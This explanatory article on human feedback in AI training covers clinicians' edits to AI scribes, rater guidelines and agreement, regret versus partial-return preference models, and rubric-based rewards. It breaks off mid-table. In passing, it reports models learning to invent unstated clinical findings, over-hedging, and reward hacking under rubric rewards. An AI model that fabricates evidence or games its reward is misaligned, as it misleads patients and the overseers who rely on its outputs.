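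It is not publicly known whether these edits are used to train the product. Researchers have studied how to train models on edits, including in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (2023), which was aimed at medical uses. *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation*, an undated company paper by Oberst, Liang and Lipton, says that Abridge collects clinicians' edits and calls them "a rich signal for modeling purposes". Abridge also says that it analyzes real notes and clinicians' feedback to improve its models. Daniel Yang, who oversees AI at the health system Kaiser Permanente, told KFF Health News that the scribe technology learns from regular visits. These statements make it likely that edits influence development, but they do not establish that any company trains directly on the edits or uses them for more than measuring quality and finding faults.

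If a company did train on signed notes, Melton-Meaux's solution could teach the model to make up plausible examination findings, which is one of the errors doctors are supposed to catch. The final note would include findings the doctor never said aloud, so a model learning to produce that note from the recording would be rewarded for writing findings it had no evidence for. Developers could avoid this by marking the parts of a note that have no basis in the recording and leaving them out of the training data.

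Doctors can also send written comments, which explain more than an edit but come from fewer people. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 50,123 appointments at which 470 doctors used Abridge. Only 467 of these appointments led to a written comment. The comments came from 55 doctors, one of whom sent 151, almost a third.

The comments revealed serious faults, including wrong drug names and doses. But Dai and colleagues caution against using them to estimate how common each fault is. For example, a large group of comments about sleep medicine seems to have come mainly from one specialist. The researchers also point out that physicians may correct an error without reporting it, so a lack of comments does not mean the notes were safe.

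Edits cover far more appointments, but a fall in editing is also hard to interpret. The software may have improved, or doctors may have learned to say aloud what it needs for the note, just as either the players or the recognizer could raise the score in the handwriting game. Doctors may also have stopped checking carefully. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told KFF Health News that "humans stink at maintaining vigilance over time". Reviewers could detect careless checking by comparing a sample of signed notes with the recordings, but they could not verify a finding that the doctor left unsaid to spare the patient.

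## Paid raters who follow written guidelines

Unlike doctors, who correct a scribe's notes while treating patients, paid raters judge a model's answers for a living. The company that pays them usually gives them written guidelines on what a good answer is. It may also compare their choices with its own and drop raters who disagree too often. This gives raters good reason to choose the answer they think the company would pick rather than the one they think is better. Doing so makes the ratings more reliable, but whether it also makes them more valid depends on the guidelines and on what the company wants its raters to contribute.

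### How a project makes its raters agree

OpenAI described the procedure in unusual detail in an early project on summarizing Reddit posts. A previous project had produced summaries that its raters liked and its researchers thought were fairly poor, because the two groups had different ideas of quality. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out to close that gap. They defined a good summary as one that was good by their own judgment, and hired people to apply that judgment to far more summaries than they could read themselves. They worked in four steps:

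1. The researchers compared many summaries, discussed their disagreements with a few hired raters, and then wrote instructions for a larger group.
2. New raters did paid practice on a shared set of summaries. For some pairs, they saw at once which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on.
3. During the main work, 10% to 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used these to measure agreement and to show raters where they had differed from others.
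4. The researchers occasionally did the task again themselves to check each rater. They kept good raters for the whole project and fired the lowest performers.

The instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance, starting with whether the summary captured the essence of the post. They gave no fixed rule for trading one quality off against another. Raters were supposed to learn this "through practice and feedback", so they had to infer an unwritten part of the standard from corrections, much as the reward model would later infer it from their judgments.

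On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest pairs to 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% on pairs they had discussed. Discussion may have raised agreement by drawing attention to mistakes that one person had missed, or by leading one person to give way to another.

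Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used a similar procedure for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, favoring people who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time on which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. These raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same suppliers, hired without a screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. The two groups may have judged material of different difficulty, but the figures don't show that screening increased agreement.

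Ouyang and colleagues told raters to prioritize helpfulness when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A rater who followed both instructions could rank the same two answers in opposite orders without changing their opinion of either answer.

Ouyang and colleagues also told raters to reward answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and the finished model hedged too much. When asked about a cannonball hitting a pumpkin at high speed, it listed unpredictable factors and several possible outcomes, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. They suspected that the instruction was partly responsible but did not test this. If they were right, the raters took a sensible instruction further than its writers intended, consistently enough for the reward model to learn to favor hedging.

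### What is known of practice in 2025 and 2026

Companies have published less about their raters since then. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Lambert says the buyer of such data and a vendor usually agree on a long document covering priorities and unusual cases, and the vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches. A contract worth about $500,000 might run for six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to throw away more of the early data than the later data. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, lists two standard checks on raters: their agreement with each other and with experts.

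Workers' accounts fit this description. In 2025 the *Guardian* interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a company that rates answers for Google's Gemini chatbot. One of them, quoted in the copy of the article in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), described her job as choosing whichever of two responses better fit the guidelines and then rating it for violations. An extract in Slashdot's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* includes her complaint that raters typically got as little information as possible, or that the guidelines changed too fast to enforce consistently. Raters in this position adapt to the guidelines and have little chance to adapt to the learning algorithm, because they do not know what it does with their answers.

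Some rulebooks also describe the model's weaknesses. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found 85 documents that the data company Scale AI had left open to anyone with the link. At least seven were confidential manuals for Google projects, which described specific weaknesses of Bard, Gemini's predecessor, and how contractors should address them. A rater who has read such a manual is likely to look for those weaknesses and may pay less attention to others.

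Rules about skipping questions also affect the feedback. Ouyang and colleagues generally told raters to skip material they lacked the expertise to judge. In late 2024, Google stopped letting Gemini's raters do so, according to Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*. Survey researchers have long known that offering a "don't know" option greatly changes the distribution of answers. Without such an option, a rater's guess about a medical question looks the same in the data as a doctor's opinion.

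### More agreement, less accuracy

A hypothetical example shows how consistency can lower accuracy. Three raters compare pairs of answers. After careful thought, all three would reach the same verdict on every pair, so each pair has a right verdict. At normal working speed, each rater reaches that verdict 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

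0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

The company finds 68% too low and gives the raters a simple rule, such as "prefer the answer that acknowledges more uncertainty". The rule picks the right answer on 65% of pairs, and everyone applies it perfectly.

| | Own judgment | Shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| One rater is right | 80% | 65% |
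| Two raters agree | 68% | 100% |
| The majority is right | 90% | 65% |

A manager who saw only the agreement figures would think the data had improved. Adding raters would not help, because every new rater would make the same mistakes.

Screening raters against the designers' own labels would reveal the problem if the designers had judged each pair carefully. But suppose they used the same rule to label the test pairs. A rater who used independent judgment would match them only when both were right or both were wrong, which is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 59% of the time. With a 75% cutoff, the company would reject this rater and keep the ones who follow the rule.

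The reward model would also become too confident. Under the standard choice formula, an 80% chance of picking the better answer corresponds to a score 1.39 points higher than the other answer's. When choices are unanimous, the gap has no such limit, so training keeps widening it until something else stops the process. On 35% of the pairs, training would be widening the gap in favor of the worse answer.

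Real raters' errors are rarely independent. In the summarization project, one rater matched the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common answer among three raters matched them 77% of the time. If their errors had been independent, three raters would have reached 81%. Two raters also agreed with each other 72% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected from independent errors. Shared training could explain why raters tended to depart from the researchers' choices on the same pairs, but so could a mix of easy pairs that everyone gets right and hard pairs on which choices are nearly random.

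Working conditions might also push raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people under sustained stress come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If stress affected a fifth of all labels and raised the chance of choosing such an answer by 15 percentage points, an even split would become 53 to 47, and more data from the same workforce would not remove the difference. They include a plan for testing this hypothesis, and they acknowledge that the evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators and that nobody has shown that stress changes preference labels.

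### Whether there is an opinion to record

Ghafouri and colleagues treat ratings as survey responses and place them on a spectrum according to how much they reveal about a person's values. *Non-attitudes*, at one end, are ratings people give because the form requires an answer. *Constructed preferences* come next. People form these on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so they reveal something but may change with the context. *Genuine preferences*, at the other end, stay fairly stable and fit with the person's other views. A fourth category, *measurement artifacts*, covers ratings from people who misunderstood the task or didn't read the answer they were rating.

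They propose four tests of where a rating belongs:

- Does the person give the same rating to the same item at another time?
- Does the rating survive a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone?
- Does it survive a change in the order of the answers?
- Does the person take a consistent position on different items that involve the same value?

To try out the first test, the researchers searched a public dataset for people who had rated an identical exchange more than once. They found 44 cases where a person's scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person had rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions describe only ratings that were already unstable, and they depend on the researchers' view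 of what a person could reasonably have an opinion about.

The second test used ratings of how harmful requests were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

In that dataset, less consistent raters also gave lower harm ratings, which explains why 18.6% of majority verdicts flipped when those raters were removed. Part of this link may be arithmetic, since someone who rates nearly everything 100 is bound to be consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing such raters would produce a better reward model. There is reason to doubt it, because in the summarization project Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out raters with low agreement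 did not help their reward model. They also found that it was better to keep even the labels raters were unsure of.

Companies could not easily use background to select consistent raters, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of how consistent people were. They could repeat a few questions and see who contradicts themselves. But the raters in the invented example would pass all four tests, because someone who always prefers the answer with more hedging will give the same verdict next month, in either order and on related questions.

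### What written principles leave to the rater

Even a long list of principles leaves raters with choices to make. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls this latitude *discretion* and measures it in two public datasets of safety comparisons, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University. The researchers had the AI model GPT-4o judge each pair of answers against 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty. In 15% to 20% of pairs, at least two principles favored different answers, and in others no principle favored either, so raters had to use discretion in both situations.

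When all the applicable principles favored one answer, raters still picked the other 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% of the time in Peking University's. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, and *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes them as misreading or ignoring the principles. Neither description seems right, because the raters had never seen the list of principles. Buyl and colleagues took it from a separate project because neither dataset came with a full set. Anthropic had largely let its raters decide for themselves what "harmless" meant. The figures therefore measure how often raters departed from GPT-4o's reading of one particular list. Some of the departures were probably careless, but others may have been good judgments about something the list left out.

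When principles conflicted, raters in Anthropic's data tended to side with rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty over being helpful or protecting free speech. This is unsurprising, since Anthropic collected the data to reduce harm. Reward models trained on the data learned a similar order of priorities, although nobody had written it down. Writing more principles would not necessarily remove the need for discretion, because a new principle can settle pairs of responses that the others didn't address but can also conflict with those principles.

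### Three roles for a rater

Whether raters should follow the company's view or their own depends on why the company wants their ratings. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters can *extend* the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide independent *evidence*, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have *authority*, in which case their decision counts because they represent the public, even if the designers disagree.

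| Role | Coyne's example of a suitable task | Whom to recruit | Does low agreement signal a problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Choosing an excited or neutral tone | People likely to judge as the designers would | Yes |
| Evidence about facts | Checking a medication dose | People with relevant expertise | Yes |
| Evidence about a community's views | Deciding whether repeating offensive song lyrics is offensive | A representative group, or people who know the community well | Not necessarily |
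| Authority | Deciding whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer | A random, representative group | Not necessarily |

Conformity suits the first role. If the company in the invented example wants its models to acknowledge more uncertainty, the right answer is the one that fits its rule, and raters who apply the rule are always right, whatever their own opinions. InstructGPT's raters mostly had this role, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

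In the second role, the same conformity removes the independence the company is paying for. Three independent opinions about a medication dose are worth more than one because the raters are unlikely to all make the same mistake. If they all follow a rule, they only repeat the opinion the company started with. Coyne accepts agreement checks for factual questions, reasoning that people who agree are probably converging on the truth, but this holds only if they reached their answers separately.

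When a project wants to learn what a community thinks, disagreement among raters can be part of the answer. If 60% of people find a joke offensive, a project that trains its raters to agree will report that either everyone finds it offensive or no one does.

The damage to the third role is more to its legitimacy than to its accuracy. A representative panel cannot overrule the company if its members must match the company's labels to keep their jobs. Coyne warns that a developer could then present its own decisions as the public's and appear to share responsibility for harm that it still largely controls. Most raters have no authority to overrule the company anyway, because nobody chose them to represent anyone. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that their contractors were the right people to decide how a model should behave.

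Projects often mix the roles. Coyne points out that Ouyang and colleagues selected raters partly for agreement with the researchers and partly for their self-reported ability to recognize text that would offend particular groups. A rater who noticed an offense that the researchers had missed would have done well on the second criterion but scored lower on the first. In its 2022 project, Anthropic did not select raters for agreement and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd", but its staff also discussed hard cases with the raters in a chat channel.

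### The case for guidelines

Raters without guidelines do not necessarily judge independently. Coyne notes that raters told only that answers should be "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whether to apply company policy, their own values or their community's standards. If each rater guesses differently, the data will mix answers to different questions, and nobody can separate them afterward. A guideline that explains what "helpful" covers can make the raters' answers more faithful as well as more consistent.

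Guidelines can also contain knowledge that raters lack. In the invented example, the rule did harm because it was right less often than the people using it. A rule that was right on 95% of pairs would have beaten the majority of three independent raters. A less accurate rule might also be good enough, because both OpenAI projects usually paid for only one label per pair. The rule should then be compared with something closer to a single rater's 80%, though a reward model trained on many similar pairs can average out some of that rater's random errors.

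There is also a moral argument. Coyne suggests that developers have a legitimate interest in how their products address users, and that using raters to extend the developers' judgment keeps them responsible for it. The public can criticize a published guideline but can't inspect the private standards of 40 contractors. The main objection is that this arrangement gives a few people at a company the power to settle questions that affect everyone else. Coyne therefore recommends separate procedures for separate questions, so that a company could train its raters to apply a house style without also training them to share its politics. Discussing their own method, Stiennon and colleagues similarly thought that researchers could reasonably set the standard for a good summary, but that more contested tasks should involve people from the groups the technology affects.

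None of these projects recorded what raters thought apart from the guidelines, so it is unclear how often the guidelines overrode a considered judgment. A company could find out by asking raters to judge a sample of pairs before they read the guidelines and again afterward. The summarization project did something similar on a small scale when it had raters write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post. This revealed ambiguities that they might have missed if they had read the post first.

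## Raters taught the formula that the algorithm assumes

Companies' guidelines for raters describe a good answer but usually leave out the preference model, the formula the algorithm uses to interpret raters' choices. When researchers find that a formula fits people badly, they normally look for a better one. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead kept the formulas and tried to change raters' behavior to fit them. They aimed to change how people express what they want without changing what they want.

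### Three ways to compare two clips

The raters compared short clips of a van driving around a grid. They could judge a clip by the reward the van earned during the clip, by how well the van was driven, or by how much its prospects had changed by the end. Each criterion is the basis of a preference model. In the formulas below, the *value* of a situation is the total reward a perfect driver could expect to earn from there on.

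partial return = sum of the rewards within the clip

regret = sum, over the clip's moves, of (value of the best available move − value of the move taken)

change in expected return = partial return + value of the final situation − value of the starting situation

The standard choice formula then turns the gap between two clips into a probability, with regret counting against a clip.

Suppose each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 and disappears once collected, and reaching the goal adds 50. The van starts six moves from the goal, so a perfect driver would finish with 50 − 6 = 44 points. In clip A, the van makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins. In clip B, it makes three moves toward the goal.

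| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −3 |
| Moves left to the goal | 9 | 3 |
| Value of the final situation | 41 | 47 |
| Best possible final score | 40 | 44 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

A rater who judges by partial return picks clip A with probability logistic(−1 + 3), or 88%, while one who judges by regret picks it with probability logistic(0 − 4), or 2%. Both raters may want the van to earn as much as possible.

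An algorithm that assumes the wrong formula will misinterpret the raters' preferences. Suppose it is given everything except the value of a coin. If the raters use regret, 98% of them prefer three plain moves to three moves with two coins, and an algorithm that assumes partial return infers that each coin is worth −2. If the raters use partial return and the algorithm assumes regret, it infers that each coin is worth 4, enough to justify the detour.

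Change in expected return gives the same numbers as regret here, −4 and 0, because nothing in the game is random. The two formulas differ when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the van is four moves from the goal and enters a tunnel, which takes one move and is equally likely to leave it one or 11 moves from the goal. Entering the tunnel is a mistake with a regret of 3, however it turns out, but if the van is lucky, its expected return rises by 2. Given a choice between a clip of the lucky tunnel trip and a clip of the van moving one step closer to the goal, a rater who goes by change in expected return picks the tunnel clip 88% of the time, and one who goes by regret picks it 5% of the time.

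Most RLHF research assumes partial return, but untrained people's choices seem to be closer to regret. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, which introduced the regret formula, tested both formulas on 1,812 choices by 50 people who had learned the van game. The average penalty, calculated as in reward model training, was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Regret therefore typically gave the option people chose a probability of about 57%, and partial return about 54%. Regret described the choices better, but neither formula described them well, which is a reason to try changing how raters choose. A developer might also prefer partial return because the algorithms that use it are simpler.

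### Displaying, teaching and asking

In every experiment, participants first learned the rules of a game by playing it. In the van game, an ordinary move cost $1, a move on brick cost $2, a coin added $1, and a roadblock subtracted $1. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 if it hit a sheep. The researchers then asked participants to compare clips from a map not used to teach the formulas. They excluded anyone who did badly on a quiz about the rules or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one.

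In the first experiment, one group saw each clip's partial return displayed beside it, another saw its regret, labeled "opportunity cost", and a control group saw neither. The researchers did not tell anyone to use the numbers. Calculating them requires the reward function that RLHF is supposed to discover, so the experiment was a test of whether people could be influenced at all.

The second experiment taught people to calculate the numbers themselves. One group learned to calculate the "score so far" (partial return), and the other learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which ranks clips by regret when they start from the same place. After some practice calculations, participants compared six pairs of clips, read an explanation of the rule with a worked example, and compared six more pairs with feedback on each choice. The researchers then told the partial return group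 not to pick a path just because the van might do better later, and the regret group not to pick one just because it had earned more so far, before everyone practiced on six more pairs. In the real task, the question also included a reminder of each group's rule, so the experiment measured the combined effect of the training and the new question.

A third experiment gave people the same lessons, then had them rate clips from a different game, in which a spaceship traveled to Earth past asteroids and gold nuggets with different rewards. This is closer to what a developer would need, because a developer who doesn't yet know the real task's reward function can't use it to teach the formula.

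The last two experiments changed only the question. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" To encourage regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" They repeated this on a map with tunnels, replacing the partial return question with "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to use change in expected return.

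The table shows how often people's choices matched the formula that the researchers wanted them to follow.

| Intervention | Target formula | People (influenced / control) | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
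| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| New question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| New question, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

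Displaying the numbers and training people in the same game each had a significant effect for both formulas. Partial return training also carried over to the new game, and the question about immediate outcomes had a smaller but significant effect. The other changes in the table were not significant. People already followed the regret formula fairly closely without any help, so there was less room to move them toward it.

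Regret training did not carry over to the spaceship game at all. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a difficult calculation and then a second game tired people out. On a seven-point scale where 7 meant "very difficult", people with regret training rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on average, compared with 1.2 for people with partial return training. They also rated their ability to work out the number lower, at 4.6 out of 7 compared with 6.0. The second difference seems more informative, because 2.4 is still near the "very easy" end of the scale. People may have been alert enough but unable to find the best route on an unfamiliar map. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead, since untrained raters already judge something like regret without calculating it.

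Wording can also have side effects. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" did not significantly move people toward change in expected return, but it made their choices fit the regret formula significantly better. The researchers had picked the questions for the earlier experiment by voting among themselves on which wordings would work best. The results suggest that developers should test a question on raters before relying on it.

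The training and question experiments were small. Their significance tests counted ratings rather than people, and each person gave about 50 ratings, so one or two unusual people could have affected a result more than the p-values imply. The researchers also excluded many participants, including 33 of the 60 people in the first question experiment. In the training experiment, they removed nine of 19 people from each of the control and partial return groups but only one of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

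### Conforming raters and a badly trained van

Matching the formula helps only if the algorithm then learns better rewards. The researchers divided each group's ratings into batches of various sizes, learned a reward function from each batch, and worked out how a van would drive to maximize it. They counted the driving as near-optimal if it achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement over random driving.

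In most of the experiments, ratings from the influenced group led to near-optimal driving more often than ratings from the control group. This happened even with regret training in the new game, where people's choices had not moved toward the formula, so some of these gains may be due to chance. The researchers judged the learned rewards by comparing curves, without a significance test.

Partial return training in the original game was the clearest exception. The trained raters followed the formula much more closely than the control group did, but the algorithm that assumed partial return still learned comparatively poor rewards from their ratings.

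This happens because ratings based on partial return can fail to show whether a move earns or costs points. Suppose an algorithm overestimates the reward for every move by 2 points, so that an ordinary move appears to earn 1 point instead of costing 1. In the earlier example, clip A's total rises from −1 to 5 and clip B's from −3 to 3. The gap is still 2 points, so the algorithm can't detect its mistake from the ratings. But under these mistaken rewards, a van can score more by driving around forever than by collecting 50 points at the goal and stopping.

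Pairs in which one clip ends early can reveal the mistake, because the extra points no longer cancel out when one clip has fewer moves. The training experiment used clips of mostly random driving, and only 72 of its 500 pairs had a clip that ended early. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 artificial ratings of pairs in which one van reached the goal early, the algorithm learned good rewards more often from every group's data. They concluded that the lack of such pairs was at least part of the problem. They generated the added ratings from the true reward function, which a developer would not have, but a developer could show people more clips in which the task ends.

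The same issue affects the display experiment. About 46% of the ratings from the group that saw partial returns were of pairs with a clip that ended early, compared with 21% in the control group. The algorithm learned better from the first group's ratings, but some of that advantage may have come from the pairs they rated rather than the numbers they saw on the screen.

Perfectly consistent raters would create another problem, which *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* demonstrates with a gamble. A safe action earns nothing, while a risky one is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10 points. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 points, but not if it is 9. In both cases, raters who always follow partial return will rank the winning clip first, the safe clip second and the losing clip last, so the algorithm cannot learn from their ratings which action is better.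 If they were sometimes inconsistent, the algorithm could roughly estimate the prize from how often they made each choice. Raters who follow regret can be perfectly consistent and still show which action is better, because they prefer both risky clips to the safe one if the prize is 11, and the safe clip to both risky ones if it is 9.

The partial return algorithm also seems to have learned better rewards from people trained on regret than from people trained on the formula it assumes. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives a likely reason. When raters use regret, the algorithm learns a score for each move that is close to zero for the best move and negative for a mistake. A system that adds these scores up as if they were rewards gets the highest possible total, zero, by never making a mistake, so the van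 still drives well even though the scores are not really rewards.

This works only if the scores are accurate enough. If errors make a loop appear to earn a small positive amount, the van will go around it forever. If every loop appears to lose points, the van will try to finish as soon as it can, even in a task where it should keep going. Knox and colleagues compared this mistaken use of the scores with choosing the highest-scoring move each time. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those, the better method could be predicted from whether the best loop appeared to gain or lose points.

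### Whether people's wants stayed the same

The display experiment is the best evidence that the preferences people express can change while what they want stays the same. All three groups had seen both partial return and regret while learning to drive the van, and the rewards were the same for everyone. The groups differed only in what was on the screen when they chose between clips. That difference is unlikely to have changed how much anyone wanted the van to earn, but it did change which clips they picked.

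Another possibility is that the interventions gave people a better understanding of the rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that a group with a better understanding should have fit both formulas best, whereas each trained group in the original game best fit the formula it was taught. This is a good argument that better understanding isn't the whole explanation. But regret training may also have taught people something about the game, since only one of the 11 people who received it was removed, compared with almost half of the people in the other two groups. The researchers accept that the two effects could be mixed.

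People also followed a rule that they did not fully accept. After partial return training, they rated how often they agreed with the rule at an average of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 after regret training. This makes sense, because a person who wants the van to reach its goal has to call clip A better while thinking that clip B was better driven. An algorithm that assumes partial return can interpret this choice, but the choice does not reflect the person's opinion of the driving. It is useful only if the algorithm then accounts for what happens after the clip.

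The experiments provide much weaker evidence about preferences people already have. Participants had no stake in the van's earnings beyond what the researchers told them to care about, and they could treat the rules of the game as facts to remember. Someone rating a chatbot's advice on a family argument has no such rules to consult. Ghafouri and colleagues point to studies in which people chose one option but rated another higher, and in which people chose differently when a treatment was described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate". If people partly work out what they want while answering, a question about immediate outcomes could lead them to care more about those outcomes, at least for that answer.

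"Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" mean different things, so a person with stable wants should sometimes answer them differently. Different answers therefore don't prove that the person's wants have changed. To find out whether training changes what people want, researchers would need to measure those wants another way before and after training. For example, they could have people do the task themselves or choose between finished results without using the formula they had been taught.

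Even then, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could not check the learned rewards as they did in the game. There, they knew exactly what a coin and a sheep were worth, so they could calculate whether a van trained on people's ratings earned as much as possible. Nobody has the corresponding numbers for honesty, tact or a user's long-term interests. A developer could confirm that training raters to follow a formula made their choices fit it better, but that would not show whether the resulting model was closer to what the raters wanted.

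Formula training also overlaps with ordinary guidelines more than the van game suggests. In principle, it only teaches raters how to compare two clips, whatever they value. But a rater told to ignore what might happen later may have to leave out something they care about. This does no harm if the algorithm works out the later consequences itself, but otherwise the model never learns about them.

### Why chatbot ratings hide the difference

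The choice between formulas has received little attention in chatbot training because raters usually judge one reply at a time. If the reply completes the task, there is no later reward to consider. Let V be the value of the best possible reply and r(A) and r(B) the rewards for the two that a rater sees. Then

regret(B) − regret(A) = (V − r(B)) − (V − r(A)) = r(A) − r(B)

Regret and partial return therefore predict the same choice with the same probability. This would apply when a user asks for the boiling point of water, reads the answer, and leaves.

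Many conversations continue, though. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to fix a program but leaves out an important detail. The chatbot can guess, which is worth 4 points to the user and ends the conversation. Or it can ask about the detail, which annoys the user (−1 point) but leads to an answer worth 10. Asking gives a total of 9, so it has no regret, while guessing has a regret of 5. A rater who goes by partial return picks the guess 99% of the time, while one who goes by regret picks the question just as often.

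The usual training method makes the higher-scoring reply more likely without adding up rewards from later turns. Knox and colleagues point out that this amounts to setting the discount factor for future rewards to zero, which they call an unexplained decision for a system that holds conversations. Under this method, the chatbot would learn to guess if trained on the first rater's choices, but it would learn to ask if trained on the second rater's, because that rater has already taken the later turns into account.

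Knox and colleagues therefore prefer to interpret the scores that chatbots learn as measures of regret. The software can be the same under either interpretation, so the difference is easy to miss, but it affects what raters should do. If training scores only the next reply, raters should consider where that reply will lead. If a developer instead adds up rewards over the whole conversation, ratings based on partial return could also teach the chatbot to ask, since −1 + 10 is more than 4. A saved comparison records only which reply the rater chose, so a developer who reuses it needs to know what the rater was told to judge.

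Outsiders rarely have this information. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), who treat RLHF partly as a form of survey design, reviewed OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation since 2017. They found that current disclosure about RLHF does not allow meaningful evaluation of deployed systems from different points of view. If companies began training raters on a formula, the meaning of the ratings would depend partly on how the question was worded and what raters had been taught, so companies would need to publish both with the ratings.

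The difference should matter more for AI agents that carry out long tasks. A rater might compare an hour in which one agent wrote tests for a program with an hour in which another added a feature that users can see. The feature could score better on partial return, while the tests could score better on regret if they prevent bigger problems later. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be most useful for language models in tasks like these, where people would compare sequences of actions. As far as they know, such comparisons are not yet widely used in training.

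Regret will also be harder to judge in these tasks. The van's raters could find the best possible final score by counting squares on a map, but few people could say what the best possible software engineer would achieve from a half-finished program. Raters would have to rely on their beliefs about what the agent can do, which may be wrong. Partial return is easier to judge because raters need to consider only the work they have seen, but the algorithm must then work out the later consequences, and it needs enough examples of finished tasks to learn from.

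Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of ratings and keeping them in separate datasets. In their example, partial return ratings show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and regret ratings show that buying the ticket was a bad decision. Similarly, one group of raters could judge what a stretch of an agent's work achieved, and another could judge whether it was sensible to do at that point. An algorithm could learn from both groups if each rating were labeled with the question the rater had answered.

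## Evaluators who turn their judgment into rubrics

The van's raters had a formula to follow, but they judged one pair of clips at a time. Other evaluators write a *rubric*, a list of separately checkable criteria for a good answer, and an AI model applies it to thousands of answers. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays. AI developers adopted them for tasks such as medical advice and legal analysis, where no program can check whether an answer is right. To write a rubric, experts have to turn a judgment they may normally make by feel into statements a machine can apply.

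### From criteria to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe how a rubric trains a model:

1. Someone writes criteria for a prompt and gives each one a weight. Faults can have negative weights.
2. The model in training writes several answers to the prompt.
3. Another model, the grader, decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
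4. Software combines these decisions into a single reward for each answer.
5. Training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

A common formula for the reward is

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that training on problems with known answers is a special case of this method in which the rubric has a single criterion.

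Suppose a parent tells a chatbot, "My baby has a fever." A pediatrician has written four criteria for grading the reply, and the chatbot produces two answers. The short answer opens by saying that a baby under three months old with a fever needs urgent care, and asks the baby's age. The long answer gives the same advice, but only after several paragraphs about thermometers and fluids.

| Criterion | Weight | Long answer | Short answer |
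|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to get medical care | 4 | Met | Met |
| Lists other warning signs | 2 | Met | Met |
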